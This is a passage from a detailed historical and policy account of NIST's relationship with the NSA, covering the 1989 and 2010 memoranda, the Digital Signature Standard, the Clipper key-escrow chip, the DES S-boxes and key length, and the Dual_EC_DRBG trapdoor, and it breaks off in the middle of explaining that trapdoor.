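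Both agencies have to agree before the project can proceed. The memorandum gives the group no chairman, voting rule or tie-breaking vote. Winning over one of the NSA's members would not help NIST much, because the test in III.7 is whether "NIST and NSA" have resolved the issue, and an agency can keep objecting whatever its employees on the panel think.

If they have still not agreed after 60 days, on April 30, either agency may take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Commerce. The NSA is content with things as they are and has no need to act, so NIST has to persuade its own secretary to spend time on an encryption project and raise it with the head of a far larger department. The memorandum sets no deadline for the two secretaries.

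If the two secretaries also disagree, the issue may be referred to the president through the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The Secretary of Defense is a member of the council by law, but the Secretary of Commerce is not. This stage has no deadline either.

The last sentence of III.7 applies throughout this process: "No action shall be taken on such an issue until it is resolved." The 60 days are therefore the time before an appeal can begin. The delay itself has no limit, so a president who never decides the question has the same effect as one who says no.

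NIST can withhold its agreement as easily as the NSA can, but a delay usually harms NIST more. The group reviews techniques for protecting sensitive information in civilian systems, which are NIST's responsibility. When a project stalls, NIST fails at the job Congress gave it, while the NSA continues to protect its own systems under its own standards and to read the foreign traffic it was worried about. The exception would be a technique that the NSA wanted civilian agencies to use. NIST could hold that up, but it didn't need III.7 to do so, because no civilian standard could reach the Secretary of Commerce without NIST.

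Under the Act, a standard that the Secretary of Commerce issued went ahead unless the president publicly overruled it. Under III.7, however, a technique cannot go ahead until somebody approves it or the NSA gives way, and if a standard never gets past the working group, there is nothing to publish. Socolar told the subcommittee that this arrangement seemed to invite the president to reject or change standards before the secretary had issued them, "without proper notification to the Congress."

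Outsiders would also have difficulty finding out. The advisory board could advise NIST on emerging problems, but it had to adopt its letters in open session and give at least 15 days' notice of its meetings. NIST could hardly have asked the board for a letter about a dispute with the NSA over an unannounced algorithm without disclosing the algorithm.

The NSA had a serious argument for reviewing projects this early. If a new technique would damage intelligence collection, or if a draft would reveal a method of attack that only the NSA knew, the president's veto under the Act would come too late. NIST would already have circulated the proposal, and foreign governments would keep what they had learned from it even if the president cancelled the standard. The idea of an appeal to the president also predated the memorandum, since the administration had asked for one in 1987.

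This argument supports a confidential review, but not a freeze without a time limit. NIST could have promised to show the NSA every project in secret and wait 60 days for a reply before making the decision itself. That would have protected the NSA's secrets while it made its case, and a president who agreed with the NSA could still have stopped the project.

### NIST's narrower reading

NIST told GAO that people were misreading III.7 and that the working group had no power to approve standards or guidelines. It said the words "to be developed" meant that the group would look only at proposed research and development in new areas. NIST also said that the NSA had presented "compelling national security concerns" about NIST's planned research and wanted a way to resolve problems before projects began.

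The text gives this reading some support, because "to be developed" describes techniques that do not exist yet. If NIST wanted to adopt an algorithm that a university had already published and tested, there would arguably be nothing left to develop or to keep from the public, so the NSA could not use III.7 to stop it.

The narrower reading changes much less for an algorithm that NIST wanted to design itself, as in the example above. The NSA could no longer block a finished standard, but it could still block the research meant to lead to one. Socolar similarly said that even if the clause covered only research, the NSA could cause "significant delay" to a project that NIST thought warranted, and the Commerce Department would have to take any disagreement between the agencies to the president, whatever the department itself thought.

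The rest of the clause is also hard to reconcile with NIST's explanation. It applies to "all matters" concerning the techniques, and the agencies could easily have limited it to early research if that was all they meant. Two officials who share an understanding can work with loose wording for years, but their successors have only the text, so Socolar asked the agencies to write any such understandings into the memorandum.

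The agencies instead explained themselves in later letters of clarification to Congress. Such a letter can show how current officials intend to behave, and they would be embarrassed to act otherwise. But it does not amend a signed agreement, and Schneier's 1996 reprint of the memorandum still has section III.7 with the phrase "all matters," the 60-day period and the freeze.

The argument continued after the letters. The advisory board's planned topics for 1991 included the memorandum and a rewrite of NSDD-145. By then the board had an outside chairman, Willis Ware of the research organization RAND, because consultations with Congress had led to the conclusion that a NIST official should not hold the post.

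### The memorandum of 2010

In 2010 the two agencies signed a second memorandum. According to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST gave both versions to the outside experts who reviewed its cryptographic work in 2014, and the document list for their May 8 teleconference includes each one separately. NIST also included a link to its memorandum with the NSA in the public materials from that review.

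Critics saw the new agreement as a further gain for the NSA. The digital rights group Access Now wrote in *It's not you, it's me*, a commentary on the 2014 review, that the agencies had added six agreements, extending the Technical Working Group's purpose and increasing the NSA's role in setting standards. The fourth requires NIST to draw on the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "to the greatest extent possible." The last requires NIST to consult the NSA on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and techniques "for non-national security applications." Access Now called this a recipe for "mission creep."

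These two provisions are less new than Access Now suggested. The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" comes from clause I.4 of the 1989 memorandum, and the duty to involve the NSA in all cryptographic matters comes from I.6, in almost the same words.

| Subject | 1989 | 2010, as Access Now describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the NSA's expertise | "To the greatest extent possible," for telecommunications security standards | "To the greatest extent possible," for cybersecurity |
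| Cryptography | NIST requests the NSA's assistance on all matters | NIST consults the NSA on all matters outside national security applications |
| Technical Working Group | Six members, three from each agency | Continues, with a wider purpose |

The change in the first row could be significant because telecommunications security is only one part of cybersecurity. A duty that once applied to some of NIST's standards may now apply to most of them. The new wording on cryptography mainly made explicit what was already true, since the 1989 memorandum dealt with civilian systems and left the NSA in charge of the others. This part of the agreement also largely restated NIST's statutory duty to consult, which dated from 2002.

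What happened to III.7 matters more, but Access Now's account leaves it unclear. Access Now describes the working group's 1989 task of checking that standards are consistent with national security, and warns that the NSA might want to weaken public standards for national security reasons. Its list of changes includes neither the removal nor the renewal of the review before disclosure, the 60 days or the freeze. The group survived, so some form of joint review probably did too, but that does not show that the NSA could still halt a civilian project in 2010.

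### The promised revision

In July 2014, the visiting committee advised NIST's managers to review the required interaction with the NSA and to ask for changes wherever it hindered NIST's independence. NIST replied in February 2015 that it was reviewing the current memorandum and "will develop a revised version." The new text was to reflect current needs and the principles in NIST's new account of how it develops standards, including its mission of producing strong cryptography for systems outside national security.

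NIST published the final version of that account in March 2016. NIST wrote that a memorandum "governed" the NSA's cooperation, but gave no date for it and did not say whether the promised revision had taken place. It described the working relationship in more detail than the 1989 memorandum had. Technical staff from the two agencies meet every month to discuss joint work and future priorities. NSA employees may comment on drafts, co-write publications with NIST's staff or submit algorithms of their own.

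NIST also made commitments that would be hard to reconcile with a broad reading of III.7. It wrote that the final decision about what goes into a standard "rests with NIST," and that it would publicly announce a project once it decided to work on one. It repeated its 2014 promise to credit the NSA's contributions and extended it to comments made at the monthly meetings. NIST could not honestly have claimed the final decision if the old freeze was still in force, unless it still believed the clause covered only research. So by 2016 the agencies had probably dropped the freeze, stopped applying it or kept to the narrow reading from 1989.

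*NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, a web page about records that NIST released because of lawsuits, provides one further sign that they did revise the agreement. It quotes an internal NIST summary of the agency's response to the Snowden leaks, which lists "re-setting MOUs and interactions with the NSA" as done. MOU is the usual abbreviation for memorandum of understanding, so the plain meaning is that NIST had renegotiated at least one agreement. But the summary reads like a list of achievements, which might present an unfinished review as finished, and the quotation gives no date, signatories or terms.

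*Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), NIST's public list of materials from the 2014 review, still links to a single memorandum and mentions no successor, although NIST last updated the page on December 4, 2026. This is weak evidence that no successor exists, because the page is an archive of one review and NIST would not necessarily add later documents to it. On balance, a revision after February 2015 seems more likely than not, but it is unconfirmed. If one exists, NIST has not put it where a reader looking for the old memorandum would find it, which is a poor result for a promise that came out of a transparency review.

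The lawsuits also produced some evidence of how the agencies worked together after the promise. According to the same web page, the email address for NIST's post-quantum cryptography team, which was choosing algorithms to withstand future quantum computers, reached more NSA employees than NIST employees. The page lists eleven NSA employees, as well as two meetings scheduled for January 2016, which it calls secret. The page's compiler was suing NIST and chose the examples, and NIST disclosed in March 2016 that it met the NSA monthly, so the existence of such meetings was not hidden for long. Receiving a team's email also does not give someone a vote on its decisions. Still, an NSA employee who reads the team's messages can influence a choice long before any formal disagreement, in which case the clauses about secretaries or presidents would never apply.

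### Whether the memoranda changed the law

The 1989 memorandum was an agreement between the directors of two agencies and could not amend an act of Congress. Socolar accepted that it did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, who could in theory have issued a civilian standard while the working group was still deadlocked. NIST could also have withdrawn by giving six months' notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center was therefore right to write that the memorandum only "purported" to transfer NIST's authority back to the NSA. Even that description is too strong for the agreement as a whole, since I.2 preserved NIST's right to reject the NSA's guidelines.

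The secretary had less freedom in practice than in law. Under the Act, NIST submitted standards to the secretary. If NIST's director kept the promise in III.7, a disputed proposal would not reach the secretary, who would then have nothing to issue. Socolar concluded that the memorandum increased the "burden of leadership" on the secretary, who would have to take an active interest in technical disputes to prevent the NSA from winning them by default.

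Most of the other clauses described how the agencies already worked or would have worked anyway. NIST needed the NSA's help with cryptography with or without a promise to ask for it, and two agencies in the same field would sensibly share plans. Clause III.7 departed from the arrangement Congress had made. Congress had given NIST a decision that only a president could overturn, and only in public. NIST then agreed not to make that decision over the NSA's objection until someone higher up had settled the matter in private. The clause had this effect even on NIST's narrow reading, though to a lesser degree. The NSA would not have needed to use the clause often, because NIST's staff had good reason to avoid proposing anything they expected the NSA to hold up.

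In 2002, Congress brought the law closer to this practice by requiring NIST to consult the NSA. The House passed an amendment in 2014 to remove the NSA from that requirement, but the requirement is still in force. Congress has never enacted anything like the freeze, so if the two agencies ended their current memorandum, NIST would still have to consult the NSA but would have no legal obligation to wait for its agreement.

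## The Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper chip: civilian standards designed by the NSA

The Technical Working Group that the 1989 memorandum set up spent much of its first two years on a standard for signing electronic documents. Its NIST members wanted a published algorithm, preferably one already in commercial use, but in 1991 NIST proposed one that the NSA had designed. In 1993 NIST proposed another NSA design, a secret cipher for telephone calls that became known as Clipper, after its chip. The Commerce Department approved both as FIPS in 1994.

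### What a digital signature does

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used a dispute like the following to explain why electronic commerce needed digital signatures. A client orders shares from a stockbroker by computer, the price falls, and the client denies having sent the order. If the two share a secret key, the broker can use it to check that no outsider altered the message, but this does not settle the dispute, because the broker could have forged the order with the same key.

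The client signs with a private key that no one else knows, and anyone can look up the related public key and use it to check the signature. The client first runs the order through a hash function, which condenses it into a short number called a digest, and then signs the digest.

The leading commercial method was RSA, named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. In a toy version, the client's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the digest 4, the client raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The broker raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the digest of the order, so the signature is valid. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

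The same keys can also encrypt messages. To send the client the number 4, the broker raises it to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Only the client can recover the 4, by raising 31 to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. People mostly use this to send each other the key for a faster cipher, so two strangers can start a private conversation without meeting first or trusting a third party with the key. A federal signature standard that used RSA would also have spread a tool for secret communication.

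NIST's proposal, the Digital Signature Algorithm, was meant only to sign. It uses a large prime number *p*, called the modulus, a smaller prime *q* that divides *p* − 1, and a suitable number *g*. The private key is a number *x*, and the public key is *y* = *gˣ* mod *p*, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Nobody knows a fast way to get from *y* back to *x* when *p* is large. To sign a digest *h*, the signer picks a new secret number *k* and computes two values:

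*r* = (*gᵏ* mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*

The person checking the signature combines *h*, *r*, *s* and the public key in a calculation that produces *r* if the signature is genuine. Unlike RSA, this process never turns the signature back into the digest, so it has no decryption step that someone could use for secret messages.

NIST chose to limit the standard to signatures; the mathematics did not require it. *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard* (1994), an appendix to OTA's report, cites the engineer Stephen Kent as noting that the algorithm is a variant of ElGamal, an earlier method that can encrypt. Lynn McNulty, NIST's associate director for computer security, told Congress, "We wanted a technology that did signatures—and nothing else—very well."

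### How the working group reached an NSA design

NIST had tried to write a public-key standard before. On June 30, 1982, it invited anyone to submit an algorithm, and RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA, was willing to negotiate the rights. NIST ended the project at the NSA's request, according to a 1987 NIST memorandum cited in GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993). The 1982 invitation was the only formal chance outsiders had to offer an algorithm before NIST chose one.

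In 1989 NIST asked the NSA to help it evaluate candidates for a new standard. NIST wanted a public algorithm that programmers could implement in software as well as hardware, and preferred one that could both sign messages and exchange keys. The three NIST members of the working group favored RSA. Seven months after NIST's first request, the NSA briefed NIST on its work, and the NIST representatives noted that the NSA had excluded RSA.

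Much of what happened next became public because Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an advocacy group, requested the records in August 1991. CPSR wrote that NIST denied the entire request. The group sued, and NIST released documents it had heavily censored at the NSA's insistence. In 1993, CPSR's lawyer, David Sobel, quoted several of them in EPIC's *New NIST/NSA Revelations*.

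On January 31, 1990, NIST reported that the search for a publicly known algorithm had not succeeded and that it was "difficult, if not impossible," to reconcile what the NSA, NIST and the public each wanted. On March 22 the NSA presented a classified proposal, along with a position paper explaining why it had chosen those algorithms. The paper was Top Secret with a codeword restriction, and only senior NIST officials with the right clearances could read it, at the NSA. NIST therefore could not have published the full reasons for the choice, even though the standard was for unclassified information.

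In July the NIST members told their director, John Lyons, that the group had met 18 times in 13 months and that more talks on the subject would achieve little. They asked for a decision. An October memo about patents mentioned questions that NIST would have to deal with "if we ever get our NSA problem settled."

Clinton Brooks, special assistant to the NSA's director, disputed the impression these papers give. He told OTA that they left out discussions at other levels and that NIST's management had agreed with the NSA about developing a signature standard. He could well be right, since the frustrated memos came from the working group and the censored passages may contain more agreement. If so, NIST's managers accepted a design that their own specialists had not wanted. McNulty maintained that NIST took technical advice and "made the final choice," which is formally true, but by then the NSA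 had ruled out the candidate that NIST's specialists preferred.

GAO found that neither agency had ever used the memorandum's appeal procedure to take a disagreement to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, although they had disagreed at several meetings over whether to have a standard for exchanging keys. NIST did not propose such a standard.

In 1989 NIST wanted to write a standard for generating unpredictable keys for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal cipher of the time. The NSA disapproved and gave no help, and NIST dropped the idea. According to a NIST memorandum, the NSA mainly worried that the standard would help private companies build stronger key-management systems and so improve their security. The NSA offered to generate keys itself for agencies and some private users, but NIST had noted that companies did not want government-made keys.

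A NIST representative told GAO that NIST lacked the resources to develop and evaluate algorithms without help. The NSA could therefore stop a project by declining to work on it, so it did not need the freeze in the memorandum. GAO concluded that NIST had followed the NSA's lead on certain standards for private communication.

### The objections and the repairs

NIST published its proposal on August 30, 1991. In the notice, NIST stated that it had considered the effects on national security and law enforcement, but it did not acknowledge until after CPSR sued that the NSA had developed the algorithm. According to CPSR's *New Docs Reveal NSA Involvement in Digital Telephony Proposal* (1993), the FBI regarded the standard as the "first step in our plan to deal with the encryption issue."

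Ninety of the public comments were negative and 13 endorsed the standard. The most serious technical complaint was about the modulus, which NIST had fixed at 512 bits. An attacker who works out a private key can forge its owner's signature, and a larger modulus makes the key harder to work out. GAO testified in May 1992 that the protection was so weak that it was unclear whether "any practical purpose would be served" by requiring agencies to use the standard.

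Critics also said that the algorithm was too slow at verifying signatures, which RSA could do faster. Verification is usually more frequent than signing. A person signs a check once, for example, but several parties may verify the signature as the check is processed. Companies including IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, and many in the industry expected to have to support one method for the government and another for everyone else.

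The NSA's role led some critics to suspect a hidden weakness in the algorithm. In answers circulated by the PRIVACY Forum, the NSA said that it had approved the algorithm for signing classified data in selected systems and that a pilot project was using it for military command messages. This is fairly good evidence against a deliberate flaw, because anyone else who found the flaw could have forged orders to American commanders. It doesn't address the other complaint, that the government had chosen the algorithm for its inability to keep messages secret.

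In December 1991 the advisory board that Congress had created under the Computer Security Act voted to tell NIST's director that the proposal had grave problems. The following March it unanimously called for a national review of cryptography policy. It also resolved, though not unanimously, that the Secretary of Commerce should wait for the review before considering the standard. NIST went ahead anyway. Congress later asked the National Research Council for a two-year study, which the board endorsed as the best response to its call for a review.

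NIST fixed much of what the critics had objected to. A revised draft in February 1993 allowed a modulus of up to 1,024 bits. Researchers found ways to run the algorithm more efficiently, and NIST issued a separate standard for the hash function, which the first proposal had lacked.

The patent dispute took longer to resolve. NIST had promised a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties, and gave this as one reason for not choosing RSA. But a partnership called Public Key Partners controlled several patents that might cover the new algorithm. In June 1993, to avoid a lawsuit, the government proposed giving the partnership an exclusive license to the NSA's invention. Governments and private individuals could have used it for free, while companies selling products would have paid. The advisory board objected that the original goal had been lost, and most potential users who responded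 opposed the terms. The Clinton administration then decided that the standard had to be royalty-free. NIST concluded that there were no valid patent claims against it, though in June 1994 the partnership had still not said whether it would sue.

The Secretary of Commerce approved the Digital Signature Standard as FIPS 186 in May 1994. NIST told critics that the algorithm was not intended for key exchange, and it had no plans for a separate standard for it. An agency that wanted to exchange keys electronically still had to find another method, such as RSA.

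The standard is still in use, but in 2023 NIST stopped approving the NSA's original algorithm for new signatures. NIST had added RSA signatures in 1998 and later elliptic-curve signatures, which the NSA would also put on its own lists.

### How Clipper was supposed to work

The NSA's other design encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. The NSA offered the technique to NIST in 1990. According to GAO, NIST rejected it because the algorithm was secret and could not be implemented in software. NIST exercised real authority in rejecting it, and the decision stood for about three years.

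In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to the NSA's system and agreed to buy a significant number of devices using it. He wrote that the NSA drew up the plans hurriedly, but GAO's dates suggest that the agency adapted a design it already had.

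On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the new system, and the president directed the Commerce Department to write a standard for it. NIST therefore had to standardize a technique it had rejected, and no dispute had gone through the working group's appeal procedure. The public could first comment that June, more than three years after the NSA began work.

The cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than the DES key, so trying every key would take about 17 million times as many attempts. Each Clipper chip also had a serial number and a permanent "unit key." The manufacturer programmed the chips under the supervision of two government offices, the escrow agents, each of which kept one part of every unit key. Neither part was of any use alone. To recover the key, someone had to compare the two parts and write a 1 wherever they differed and a 0 wherever they matched. For example,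 if one part began 1011 and the other began 1101, the key began 0110.

A wiretap would have worked as follows:

1. Two telephones agree on a temporary session key for the call.
2. The sending chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key. It packs the result with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum into a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. The chip encrypts this field with a "family key" common to all the chips, and sends it ahead of the conversation. The receiving chip checks the field and will not decrypt the call without a valid one.
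4. An agent with legal authority records the call, opens the field with the family key and reads the serial number.
5. The agent takes the serial number to the two escrow agents, certifies that a wiretap has been authorized, and receives both parts of the unit key.
6. The unit key unlocks the session key, which unlocks the call.

The attorney general, Janet Reno, chose NIST and an office of the Treasury Department as the escrow agents. NIST therefore both issued the standard and held half of every key, while the NSA, according to Schneier, developed the program. NIST first estimated that escrow would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The annual figure was several times NIST's entire computer security budget.

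### The arguments over escrow

The government argued mainly that cheap, strong encryption would undermine wiretaps, particularly when the police needed to understand a call in time to prevent a crime. James Kallstrom of the FBI told Congress that court-authorized surveillance had led to more than 22,000 convictions in the ten years to 1992. Kammer agreed on NIST's behalf that "government standards should not harm law enforcement/national security." Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist, argued that people were free to use other encryption but that the government would be irresponsible to promote a standard that defeated its own investigators.

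Critics asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. Jo Ann Harris, an assistant attorney general, answered that many would if escrowed products became cheap and common, because criminals also need to talk to banks and other legitimate businesses. Her argument was plausible only if Clipper first won most of the market.

Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, told a Senate subcommittee that if strong encryption turned out to be a mistake, the country could regulate it ten years later, since people replace electronic equipment quickly. He thought a bureaucracy with surveillance built into everyone's equipment would be much harder to remove. Blaze later pointed out that, according to the federal wiretap report for 2010, officers encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.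 The figures cover criminal wiretaps, not the NSA's work abroad, and predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps, so they support Diffie's case for waiting ten years better than any claim that encryption never hinders the police.

The second argument was that the NSA was better at designing ciphers. OTA accepted that private companies had historically been less capable of developing and testing them. Critics replied that outsiders could not check Skipjack. The administration let five outside experts, including Denning, examine it under security clearances, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Their report was some evidence that the cipher was secure, but a secret review by five people could not replace years of public attempts to break it.

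The government also could not easily publish the cipher. OTA explained that one reason for the secrecy was to keep people from building Skipjack without the access field, which would have given them the cipher's full strength without escrow. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) treated escrow as a broad idea with many possible forms, so secrecy was a requirement of this design rather than of escrow in general.

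NIST received comments on the proposal from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. OTA described the comments as "almost universally negative." The commenters questioned the secret algorithm, the NSA's role, the cost, and the effects on individual rights and American exports. The Commerce Department approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard as FIPS 185 in February 1994, with the classified algorithm and the escrow system intact. Its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

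### Blaze's finding

The NSA had given Blaze a sample card with Capstone, a related chip for computer data, and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. Blaze tested whether the chip could force people to send a usable access field, but did not know how Skipjack worked and did not try to break it.

The checksum was the weak point. A receiving chip had no access to the other chip's serial number or unit key, so it could only test whether the 16-bit checksum fitted the current session. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could feed random fields to a chip until it accepted one, then send that field instead of the real one. The other telephone would decrypt the call normally, but an agent who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

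*The New York Times* reported the finding on its front page in June 1994, and Denning told the newspaper that it did not undermine Clipper. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* made the same case in more detail. NIST argued that the method did not help anyone eavesdrop on users and that, by Blaze's own estimate, it took 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a telephone call. It also said that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the message twice.

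NIST was right that a 28-minute delay mattered for telephone calls, but it would matter much less for an email or a stored file, which Capstone was also meant to protect. NIST's last point, that evasion was already easy, was more damaging to Clipper than Blaze's finding. If that was true, the system would mainly catch people who did not try to avoid it, and every user would bear the cost and risk of escrow for that limited benefit.

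### Why Clipper failed

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. Its telephone device cost about $1,100, and the Justice Department bought 9,000 of them. By late spring 1994 NIST held keys for 17,000 chips, but few other agencies had announced plans to use the system. The Federal Reserve, for example, said it would keep using DES. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a secret American cipher whose keys the American government kept. Blaze thought escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because software was making encryption almost free and Clipper required special hardware.

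In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore said that the administration would keep Clipper for telephones but consider alternatives to it for computer networks, including unclassified algorithms and software. Officials then promoted similar schemes under the name "key recovery." They had no legal power over which encryption Americans used within the country, so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, they made products with key recovery easier to export and counted on companies not wanting to make two versions. By the end of the decade the government had given up on key recovery and relaxed the export rules.

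OTA saw the two standards as parts of one strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break. The government would first standardize a signature method that did not encrypt, then encourage people who needed encryption to use a kind that it could read. The FBI's description of the signature standard as a first step supports this view. But neither standard displaced its competitors, as the strategy required.

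The signature standard survived largely because NIST had published the algorithm. Outsiders could point out that a 512-bit modulus was too short, and NIST could lengthen it without changing the design. A company that distrusted the NSA could study the mathematics itself. People could also object to Clipper's escrow and secrecy, but escrow was the system's purpose and the system needed secrecy to work, so NIST could not remove either and still have the standard the president had ordered.

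Public comment did not get NIST to add key exchange to the signature standard, because the NSA and the FBI opposed it. Clipper's secret design does not fully explain its failure, since the chip was also expensive and gave buyers nothing in return for handing over their keys. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and within a year the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack did not break the full cipher, so the five reviewers had probably been right about it, but by then hardly anyone was using Clipper.

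## The Data Encryption Standard and Dual_EC_DRBG: secret advice in two public standards

NIST published every step of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 and of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, in 2006. Unlike Skipjack, both were open to public study, but each contained fixed numbers that the government did not explain. The NSA had advised on the numbers in DES and supplied those in Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers suspected that each set hid a weakness only the NSA knew about, which was very probably true of Dual_EC_DRBG but not of DES.

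### The tables in DES

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that approved a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's solution developed into DES, with technical advice from the NSA. Don Coppersmith, who worked on the design, recounted this history in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

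DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and scrambles them over sixteen rounds. In each round, it combines one half with part of the key by XOR, the same bit-by-bit comparison that rejoined the two parts of a Clipper key. It then looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four, and XORs the output into the other half. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of simple equations and solve for the key.

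NIST published the tables but not the reasons for their contents. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, one of seven experts who reviewed NIST's cryptographic work for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology in 2014, recalled that the tables differed from those in Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES came, and that nobody explained the changes. People began to ask whether the NSA had planted a trapdoor, a secret way to defeat a cipher that looks sound to everyone else. The Senate's intelligence committee made a classified study of allegations that the NSA had been improperly involved in developing DES, and released an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Coppersmith was still responding to such allegations in 1994.

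### What the tables were for

Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. DES resisted it far better than it would have with randomly chosen tables, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, an online encyclopedia article. In 1994 Coppersmith disclosed that IBM's designers had known about the technique as early as 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it.

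The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in known places, then follows the difference through the cipher. Mixing in the key does not change this difference. Suppose the bits heading for one table are 011010 in the first message and 101110 in the second, so that their difference is 110100. If the key bits for that round are 000111, the table receives 011101 and 101001. These also differ by 110100, as they would with any other key bits.

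The attacker next has to guess the difference in the table's output. For an input difference of 110100, the first table in DES gives the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, so that guess is right a quarter of the time. By chaining such guesses through the rounds, the attacker can predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. When a pair matches the prediction, the attacker can use it to work out part of the key.

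IBM's rules made each guess unlikely to be right. No table could produce the same output difference for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and other rules made a difference spread to more tables, at least 1.6 per round on average. An attacker predicting 12 rounds must therefore guess right at about 19 tables. If the guesses are independent and each has at best a one in four chance, the attacker succeeds less than once in 275 billion tries. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

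IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers, and would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Walter Tuchman, another of the developers, recalled that IBM numbered the documents and locked them in safes, according to *Data Encryption Standard*. The secrecy also left cipher designers elsewhere unaware of the attack. By 1990 researchers had used it on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

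It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Felten wrote that the agency suggested improvements to the tables, while according to Coppersmith, IBM's own team designed them to resist an attack it already understood. But no one has found any sign that the NSA used its access to weaken the tables.

### The 56-bit key

According to Felten, the original proposal for DES had a 64-bit key, and the NSA pushed for a shorter one. Cutting the key to 56 bits made it 256 times easier to try every key. Felten knew of no technical justification for the change, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. NIST has no written record of how the government reached the decision.

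Lipner pointed out that a key shorter than Lucifer's 128 bits made DES easier to build into hardware. Space was tight enough that IBM had limited the size of the tables to fit the whole cipher on a single chip. This could explain why the designers gave up 128 bits, but it's a weak explanation for the final cut from 64 bits to 56. A key just short enough for an agency with very large computers to search would have suited the NSA, and Felten saw the episode as a possible early sign of the agency's mixed motives.

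Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, estimated that a 56-bit key was adequate until 1977, the year NIST adopted DES. NIST judged 80 bits inadequate in 2013, and if computing power doubles every 18 months, the 24-bit difference corresponds to 36 years. A 56-bit key has 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a machine that tests 100 billion a second would try them all in a little over eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. NIST published a standard for triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, in 1999, but did not withdraw its support for the original until 2004.

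Unlike a trapdoor, the short key was a weakness everyone could see, and some users were already encrypting three times before NIST told them to. The stronger tables also partly made up for the short key. Lipner wrote that Lucifer with its original tables would have given significantly less than 56 bits of protection against someone who knew differential cryptanalysis, despite its 128-bit key.

### What a random number generator does

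Software needs random numbers for secret keys and for nonces, which are numbers that computers send each other openly and use only once. A computer can collect only a little real unpredictability from its hardware, so it uses an algorithm to stretch this into as many random-looking numbers as it needs. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015) that the most important requirement is that nobody can predict some of the algorithm's output from the rest. Otherwise, an eavesdropper who sees a web server's nonce may be able to work out the key that the server generates a moment later.

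NIST's 2006 publication on random bit generation, SP 800-90, offered four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was thousands of times slower than the others. "DRBG" stands for "deterministic random bit generator," and "Dual EC" refers to two points on an elliptic curve.

### How the trapdoor works

A computer can add a point *P* on an elliptic curve to itself *s* times to get another point, *sP*. This is quick even when *s* is a 256-bit number, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

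NIST's standard lists two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and does two calculations each time it produces a block of output:

output = *x*(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = *x*(*sP*)

Here *x*( ) means the first coordinate of the point, which is a 256-bit number. The output is therefore 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. This is easy to arrange by picking *Q* and *d* first and multiplying them to get *P*. An eavesdropper who has *d* can then do the following:

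1. Record one block of output, for example from a nonce.
2. Try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values for the 16 missing bits. About half of them do not match any point on the curve, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, so roughly 32,768 candidates for *sQ* are left.
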